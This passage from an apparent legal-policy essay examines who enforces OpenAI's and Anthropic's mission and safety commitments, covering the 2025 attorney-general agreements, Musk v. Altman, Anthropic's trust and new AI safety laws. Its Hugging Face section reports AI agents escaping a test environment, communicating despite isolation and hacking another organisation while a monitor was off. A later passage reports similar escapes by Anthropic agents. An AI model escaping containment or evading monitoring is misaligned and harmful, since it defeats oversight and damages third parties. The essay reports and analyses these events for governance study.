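California's agreement is a *Memorandum of Understanding* between Bonta's office and the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025. Its main protection is a special class of shares, Class N, which lets the nonprofit alone appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit can also remove them, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell its main assets or issue more Class N shares. These rights last as long as the nonprofit holds the shares, but its board can give them up. According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

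On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the two. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least one more of its directors did not either.

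Several terms give Bonta's office information. Members of one of the nonprofit's committees must be available to meet officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period.

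Notice is weaker than a requirement of consent, however, because OpenAI can go ahead after 21 days unless the attorney general persuades a judge to intervene. The nonprofit must repay what the office spends on reviewing these transactions, including experts' fees. In the enforcement inequality, this brings the cost *c* close to zero for a proposed merger. The repayment doesn't cover an inquiry into whether the safety committee should have halted a model. The office would need experts for that too, and would have to pay for the inquiry from its own budget.

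OpenAI also promised to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. The memorandum's introduction praises the company for creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of economic benefit in the state. Most of humanity gains nothing from those jobs. Mike Fisher similarly put local employment ahead of a charity's beneficiaries when he argued for stopping the Hershey sale. Bonta has a better excuse than Fisher, because California's courts can more easily supervise a company based in the state. But the promise also gave Bonta, an elected official, something to show voters. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists it alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets as an achievement of the negotiations.

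If OpenAI breaks a term, Bonta's office can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It applies only to its two parties, and none of its 28 clauses lets donors, employees or the public enforce it. Unlike HCA's promises at Mission Hospital, OpenAI's have no general end date, but the two parties can end the agreement at any time if both consent in writing. Fisher and the Hershey trustees replaced their 2002 reform agreement in less than a year, and the school's alumni could not get a court to examine why.

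Delaware's terms are largely the same, though the list Jennings's office published contains no promise about headquarters. The office describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI". Only Delaware's voters elect Jennings, and the state earns much of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there. A tougher demand would have benefited people who cannot vote for her and might have annoyed companies that help fund her state, though this does not show that she was lenient.

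#### Whether it was a good bargain

Not For Private Gain considered the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the first plan. In its view, the public had lost the nonprofit's day-to-day control, its claim to profits above the cap, and an earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once OpenAI built it. The campaign also regretted that directors may still weigh profit against the mission on matters such as lobbying. It added that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that defines the safety committee's powers.

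Jennings answered such criticism in advance, saying that the terms would let OpenAI remain a global innovator and one of the world's largest nonprofits while keeping safety first. The charity received a stake worth about $130 billion, and the officials could not be sure of winning more in court. A judge might have ruled that the directors were entitled to choose the structure, as the Massachusetts court did when Harvard moved the arboretum's books. Not For Private Gain conceded that officials might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, because the agreements replaced a power they seldom used with scheduled meetings and specific promises.

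The negotiations count against a simple version of the under-enforcement argument. Two attorneys general spent a year or more on the case and won terms that OpenAI had not offered, although they kept almost nothing for their offices and no accident had yet frightened the public. But conditions were favourable. OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction, campaigners and journalists were watching, and the officials could get results by withholding a letter. In 2019 there was no such pressure, and neither office challenged OpenAI when it moved its staff and intellectual property.

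### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit that shared its research openly into a closed, profit-making business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial (Fortune, 2025).

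#### Standing

OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a completed gift. Gonzalez Rogers held in her January 2026 order that Musk could sue both as settlor and as someone with a special interest in the trust. She relied on *Holt*, *L.B. Research* and the American Law Institute's current restatement of trust law. Under the institute's previous restatement, a settlor could not sue merely for being the settlor. OpenAI objected that California had never formally adopted the change, but the judge thought the state's courts had followed the newer text often enough.

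OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest because he had donated through intermediaries. Some of his money went through *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a charity that owns the money once it is donated and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if donors lost standing by using an intermediary.

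The order was a significant win for donors, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, OpenAI said he had made a general gift, and the judge left that dispute for trial. The ruling is also one federal trial judge's interpretation of California law, so California courts need not follow it.

#### Too late

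The trial began in late April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims a few days earlier, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he told the jury the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

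Plaintiffs usually have a fixed time to sue after they discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. As Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the limit here was three years, so Musk needed to show that he could not reasonably have found out before August 2021. That was difficult because he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman had also sent him a draft of the subsidiary's terms in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk himself wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, kept its most important steps from him, and revealed the full extent of the change only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

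Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the result sets "a precedent to loot charities". It sets no such precedent, because neither the judge nor the jury decided whether anyone had looted one. Gonzalez Rogers warned that an appeal would be hard to win, because when Musk should have known is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

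If private enforcers of charities sue at the first sign of trouble, a court may call them meddlers with no evidence, but if they wait for overwhelming evidence, they may miss the deadline to sue. California's attorney general has longer to decide, because the state's Government Code gives the office ten years to sue over a charitable trust. A claim about the 2019 transfer might therefore still be open until 2029.

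#### A rival as enforcer

Musk has the money and determination that most private enforcers lack. He could pay for years of litigation, and his lawyers could force OpenAI to hand over documents that no campaign group would have seen. These included Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him. Without the lawsuit, the notes and the testimony about OpenAI's safety committee would not have become public so soon.

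Musk's motive was only loosely connected to the charity's purpose. He asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. In the enforcement inequality, his share *s* of the money was zero, but his other gains, *V*, could have been enormous because xAI would have had a weaker competitor. That gain did not depend on whether the charity ended up better off. If a court could either make OpenAI safer or delay its products for two years, a rival would have reason to ask for the delay, even if humanity would prefer the safety order.

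Musk's conduct gave OpenAI plenty of material to use against him. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that he had bid $97.4 billion to buy OpenAI, and that he admitted at trial that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2018 he had suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

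Musk's companies have sued often. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Another suit accuses OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (凤凰网, 2026). A rival's motive is easier to defend in the antitrust suit than in the charity suit, because competition law exists partly to protect companies from being shut out of a market. Charity law has no such purpose, so a court that lets a rival sue as a donor has to examine carefully what he asks for.

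The timing of Musk's lawsuit fits the under-enforcement argument. By September 2020 he had the standing of a major donor, ample money and enough information to complain in public, but he did not sue until he owned a competitor. He attributes the delay to OpenAI's secrecy, and the Microsoft investment in 2023 did reveal a great deal. But the jury found that he could have sued in time, so he probably didn't sue before 2021 mainly because he lacked a strong enough reason.

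### The Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a dangerous model without going to court, by refusing to approve it. This makes it the quickest and cheapest enforcer of OpenAI's mission. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

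Much enforcement takes place out of sight, including these requests and an attorney general's warning letters. The requests are difficult to assess because OpenAI has not explained which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company did in the meantime. The absence of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they were unwilling to give. Kolter may be right, but he was testifying in a case in which OpenAI wanted to show that the charity's safeguards worked, which is a reason to want the details.

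An attorney general's office gains nothing by suing a charity's trustees, but the nonprofit loses money when its committee stops a profitable product, which complicates the committee's motive to act. If a delay reduced the company's value by $1 billion, the nonprofit's 26% stake would fall by $260 million. The nonprofit's right to extra shares adds to the pressure, since it pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value the same number of shares at about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution.

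Directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, which formally removes this conflict. But the nonprofit's money pays for its charitable work, so a director could sincerely believe that a larger fortune also serves the mission.

In September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months of the agreements, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As company directors they must weigh shareholders' returns in most decisions, and as nonprofit directors they are supposed to supervise the company's board. The agreements require yearly training on how to keep the two duties separate. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but it had put each of them on both boards, and each ran a business that was a notable OpenAI customer.

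Kolter has some independence because he does not sit on the company's board. He can attend all its meetings and receives everything the board receives, plus any further safety information its directors get. But he can act only on what managers choose to report. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee a company with thousands of staff. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it still had no chief executive.

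The memorandum already provides a remedy for this incapacity. The company must supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Unlike a state charity office, which a legislature can underfund, the committee can get a team of engineers without the approval of anyone outside OpenAI. If it has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the directors have not asked for any. They may believe that the company's own safety teams tell them enough, but an incident in July 2026 casts doubt on that belief.

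### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and, over about two and a half days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public and reported it to the police.

According to Not For Private Gain, one warning came in May, when OpenAI staff noticed that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another, though the staff did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, responders connected some suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the safety committee about any of this.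 The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped much, because OpenAI had not yet released the models that did the damage to the public.

OpenAI described the incident as a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and acknowledged that one of its monitoring systems had not been running on the tests. In August it announced new safeguards and said it would slow some training while it put them in place. It also said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. Ten days after that announcement, it restarted its largest training run.

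#### California sues

Delaware's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, which compels the company to produce documents but does not accuse it of breaking the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of testing models they knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had admitted to officials that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

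Bonta's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of obstructing their inquiry. They say it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI had promised the same office timely information about its operations, but it needed Bonta's goodwill more then than it did in the autumn of 2026. HCA likewise became less forthcoming in North Carolina once it owned Mission Hospital.

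#### Why not charity law?

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance is something that harms a whole community, such as a polluted river. Neither law depends on OpenAI's being a charity, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company with no charitable mission.

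He had good legal reasons to do so. Under charity law he would probably have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties, and courts give directors a lot of discretion. The memorandum would also have been an awkward basis for a claim. Its most relevant promise is that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and a company can satisfy that by taking some measures, however inadequate. By contrast, if OpenAI told the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, a court can check whether it did.

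The choice also changes what the office stands to gain. Money recovered for a charity goes back to the charity, but Proposition 64, which California voters approved in 2004, reserves civil penalties from unfair-competition suits for enforcing consumer protection laws. In the inequality, *s* is above zero for the first time in any of Bonta's dealings with OpenAI. A suit about deceptive statements also has a political advantage, since the accusation is that the company misled everyone. A suit about the nonprofit's oversight would have raised the question of whether Bonta had accepted inadequate terms in 2025.

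If a court orders the foundation to pay penalties in a lawsuit, the money will come from assets that are supposed to benefit humanity, which is hard to reconcile with protecting a charity. The IRS created the same problem in Hawaii when it threatened to tax the Bishop Estate's schools for the conduct of their trustees.

#### What the suit implies about motive

Bonta's suit is a serious counterexample to any claim that an official with little to gain will not take on a rich and popular defendant. He filed it less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack and thirteen days after California's November election, too late to win anyone votes in it. His office had enough staff to bring the case. The complaint lists eight of its lawyers besides Bonta, more people than most states employ to oversee all their charities.

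But almost none of the usual obstacles to enforcement were present. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim that had gone to the police, and the story was easy to follow. In California, local prosecutors and anyone who has lost money or property can also bring unfair-competition suits, so Hugging Face might have sued if Bonta had not. An official has none of these advantages when the failure is less visible, such as when a committee approves a risky model that happens to do no harm. The case therefore supports a narrower version of the argument, that an attorney general will act against an AI developer once the harm is visible but may have little reason to act before then.

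It is less clear that Bonta's office lacked motive before July. OpenAI's own staff had not understood what the agents were doing, so the company may have had nothing to tell officials at their quarterly meetings. If so, the office lacked information, and a more eager attorney general would have acted just as late. But if someone did mention the problems in May or June and the officials did nothing until the attack was in the news, they lacked motive. The records of those meetings would help settle the question, but neither side has published them.

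The routine terms of the 2025 agreements are a better test of whether officials will act for the charity's sake. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not named one by September. The company's first public report on its mission was due at about the same time. Officials can tell without a whistleblower whether OpenAI has filled the seat or published the report, and a suit over either would cost little. But it would bring no penalties and hardly any publicity, so officials would have little reason to sue except to protect the charity.

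## Who can enforce Anthropic's trust and the AI safety laws

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation that promises to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. It has never been a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains why the company thought being a public benefit corporation was not enough. The rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders", but AI could greatly help or harm people who own no stock. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder with the power to choose most of the board.

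### A trust without beneficiaries

Courts traditionally rejected non-charitable trusts that had a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Many American states now allow these *purpose trusts*, for example to look after a pet or a grave, provided somebody can enforce them. Under section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, the person named in the trust deed can enforce the trust, or a court can appoint someone if the deed names nobody. Delaware has not adopted the code but has a similar rule.

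The trustees' job is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests that every public benefit corporation must balance. Those interests include stockholders' returns, so it would be hard to call the trust's purpose exclusively charitable, as a charity's must be. Delaware's attorney general, who negotiated with OpenAI on behalf of its charity, therefore has no obvious standing to make Anthropic's trustees do their job.

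The trust owns one Class T share, which has no claim on profits. It lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a right they have held in full since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, cited in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They advise the company and must receive notice of certain major changes, but to stop a decision they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

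Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that are renewable without limit. When it announced a later appointment, Anthropic said that trustees consult the company on new members and have no financial stake in it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, trustees may not directly hold its stock. They could still hold it through index funds, but the sums are small. A trustee with $1 million in a fund that had 2% of its money in Anthropic would have $20,000 at stake.

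The trust has advantages over an attorney general as an enforcer. It can replace a director by a vote, so its cost *c* is close to zero, and it doesn't need a judge to agree. Its trustees also lose nothing if a cautious board delays a profitable model, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit would, because it owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. But the trustees gain nothing by acting either, so whether they act depends on *V*, which for them is mostly conscience and reputation.

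The trustees also have other work. In October 2026 the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was running a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine was running a national security think tank. The other two trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah was the only one of the original five still serving, and one seat was empty.

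The trustees have sometimes been slow to use their powers. A 2024 complaint, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, pointed out that they had not replaced two trustees who had left months earlier or filled a vacant board seat. In May 2026 Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four board seats, and it was still vacant on 7 October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break ties. The trustees may have been searching carefully before a very large share offering, but in the meantime the trust lacked the working majority that is supposed to be its main power.

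### Suing the trustees

Suppose the trustees left seats empty for years, or elected anyone Amodei proposed. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's outside lawyers, the company could take them to court, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of its equity for long enough. The account mentioned no right for the public to sue.

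The agreement stayed private until Anthropic filed it as an exhibit in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. For the three years before that, outsiders could not check how much stock a plaintiff needed or how long they must have held it. The exhibit is the binding text, but even the lawyers' summary is enough to show a problem with motive.

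The company's board would normally decide whether to sue the trustees, but the trustees elect most of the board. A director who proposed a suit could lose their seat before the case began.

Large stockholders are more independent of the trustees. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering in November 2026. Anthropic had earlier put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion and Amazon's stake about $200 billion.

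If the trustees chose directors who delayed a model and the share price fell by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2 billion. If they neglected safety and the price rose by 1%, it would gain as much. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing capacity, so they profit from its growth twice. They have a strong reason to watch the trustees, but it is mostly a reason to object to caution. (Zinner stresses that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights over Anthropic does not show that they have used them to press the company.)

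The clause is defensible. A purpose trust needs an enforcer, and a stockholder could sue only because the trustees had broken the trust's terms, not because it disliked their choices. Those terms require a balance, so a judge should reject a claim that the trustees had to maximise profit. Large stockholders would also suffer if an AI accident ruined the company. But much of the harm that the trust exists to prevent would fall on people outside Anthropic, who cannot sue. And unlike an attorney general, who may merely lack a reason to enforce a charity's purpose, Anthropic's largest outside stockholders may have a reason to prefer that the trustees neglect part of the trust's purpose.

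Stockholders can also sue Anthropic's directors over the same balance under section 367. Now that the company is listed, they need to own only $2 million of shares, about 24,000 at the offer price. The trust's single share has no market value, so the trust apparently could not bring such a suit alone and would have to replace the directors instead.

### Changing the trust

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the trustees to agree most changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that such structures are rarely right the first time.

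Critics worried that the failsafe might leave the trust without meaningful power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders opposed. But the company charter in force before the public offering, which loops examined, gave stockholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary shares. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

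The public offering changed who could use an override. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, created a single Class F share for a company owned by the seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days.

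The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so no proposal that needs a majority of it can pass against them. That is good protection against impatient investors, and Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes in any case. But 50.1% is not a supermajority, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which carry votes only on specified protections.

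The founders' share therefore matters more for changing the trust than for suing its trustees. The founders cannot decide alone whether the company sues, because their share elects only three of the seven directors. Together with the employees, however, they could overrule the trustees. If that power extends to rewriting the trust agreement, the two groups could also change who may sue.

Employees might resist a public attempt to weaken the trust. Many probably joined because of the company's mission, and such an attempt could drive some of them away. But they also tend to own stock, and Rijo reports that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the voting shares. Employees who left for another AI company in protest would therefore lose their say over the trust.

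#### Trusting the founders

The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock and can do so without losing control. A founder with 240 million shares would still keep about $4 billion of stock at the offer price. That is much less than they could have kept, so the pledge would reduce their financial interest in putting growth first.

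Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the danger from ordinary investors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, he says that Twitter's directors could not have refused so high an offer just because they didn't trust Musk to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors could weigh that concern, and Anthropic's structure makes it hard for investors to replace directors who do.

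The structure gives much less protection if the founders change their minds. The trust is then the main safeguard, but the founders could overrule it with the employees' help. Mowshowitz adds that the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may matter more once enough founders have left, because he expects the trust to be running the company by then.

An unchangeable trust would also be dangerous, because Anthropic's trustees elect their successors, and the Hershey alumni found how hard it is to correct such a board from outside. But Anthropic gave the power to change the trust to people with large financial or professional interests in the company, and they can use it without any outsider's agreement.

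Anthropic gives outsiders some information. It has published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, with a closing commentary by the trust. That is more than Delaware law requires. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". But Anthropic chose the report's five goals and assessed itself against them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by the Associated Press, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. A reader who thought Anthropic had failed that test could publish a reply but could not make the trustees answer it.

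### Four laws and their enforcers

Public officials enforce AI safety laws, which apply to developers whatever their legal form. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report certain serious incidents within 15 days. They may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance.

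New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Law | Who may enforce it | Main penalty | What outsiders can do |
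|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | Anyone can report a serious incident to the state's emergency office. Some employees can sue if their employer punishes them for raising safety concerns. |
| New York's RAISE Act | The attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | They can complain to officials but cannot sue under the act. |
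| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall. | Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint. A panel of scientists can send the Commission an alert. |

The fourth law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could give officials the kind of information that California's attorney general says OpenAI withheld from his office this year.

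The penalties differ greatly in size. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, and the EU's 3% cap on penalties would be about $2 billion. A Californian penalty could still embarrass a company and worry its customers, but the amount alone gives the company little reason to change a valuable product.

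The small penalty also weakens the attorney general's financial reason to sue. If an SB 53 case cost $2 million, like the charity suit in the earlier example, the state would end up $1 million worse off even if it were certain to win on a single violation. The main benefit would be a ruling that made every developer take its framework seriously. People around the world would share that benefit, but *V* includes only the part that voters or officials care about.

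### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, required additional safeguards at that risk level against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

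OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Critics thought the wording was clear and said OpenAI should have changed the framework before the release if it meant something else.

Either side could have been right, and a court could have settled the question by reading the framework and OpenAI's safety report. But The Midas Project had no way to bring the question to court. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and a watchdog concerned about safety has lost neither. The Midas Project could then only send officials more evidence and seek publicity.

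Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Such answers are normal and protect companies from damaging rumours, but they leave the complainant unable to tell whether officials are building a case, have decided that OpenAI was right, or have not read the complaint. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain could still say only that "some have claimed" the release broke the law.

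Bonta's office probably knew about the allegation when it stayed silent, since the allegation rested on documents that OpenAI had published. The office also had enough staff to bring a case, as it showed in November by suing OpenAI over other conduct. Officials may have thought the case was weak, and losing the first case under a new statute could have made later ones harder to win. They may also have seen little to gain from suing over a model that had not visibly hurt anyone.

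#### A company's right to rewrite its promises

OpenAI soon changed what the attorney general could enforce. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this new framework is a narrower and weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, and SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the new framework.

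The older framework commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches a "critical" level of ability in certain dangerous fields. The new one omits this commitment. The older framework provides for outside groups to test models and safeguards, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers released models.

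SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes them with a justification. No official has to approve them, whereas California's attorney general must approve the sale of a nonprofit hospital. This freedom is useful because safety methods change quickly and a state office might be slow to approve improvements. But a company that can be penalised for breaking promises it wrote itself has a reason to promise less. OpenAI has reduced its legal risk by keeping the older framework as a voluntary policy, though the public can still criticise the company if it ignores those commitments.

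The omission of internal models matters because unreleased OpenAI models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 may not have required a report of that attack either. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the attack injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue over whether the attack met that test. This may be one reason Bonta chose other laws for his November suit.

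### The European Commission

European law gives outsiders slightly more influence. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a *downstream provider*, a company that builds its own product on someone else's model, can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons and identify the relevant facts and provisions. Article 90 lets the independent scientific panel alert the AI Office to a specific EU-wide risk, or to a model that should fall under the stricter rules for systemic risks.

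A downstream provider has useful information, because it tests the model and depends on the developer's documentation, but it also has commercial reasons not to complain. A start-up that relies on OpenAI's model may not want a dispute with OpenAI, and if its complaint succeeded, the Commission might restrict the model its product runs on. People harmed by a model have no equivalent right to complain under Article 89.

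The scientists do not have that conflict. But their alert allows the Commission to use its powers without obliging it to, and the act gives neither them nor a downstream provider an express right to a decision. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so national authorities cannot take over if it does nothing.

In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Not For Private Gain, somebody had accidentally left Anthropic's models in an environment that did not isolate them. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over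 agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

An investigation would not show that either company had broken the law. The AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, even a determined enforcer that can impose large penalties would lack the legal power to deal with some of the most alarming incidents so far.

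The plan is nevertheless evidence against assuming that a single public enforcer will be passive. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, so the Commission has fewer local jobs and less tax revenue to protect than California officials do. But after the Commission fined Google in 2025, President Trump threatened to retaliate through trade policy, so the officials who enforce Europe's technology laws must consider whether a case will hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, which lowers *V*.

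Like Bonta's suit, the Commission's questions came after the companies had disclosed a frightening event. The Commission's motive will be easier to judge when a downstream provider or the scientific panel reports a risk that has not yet become news.

### The case for a single public enforcer

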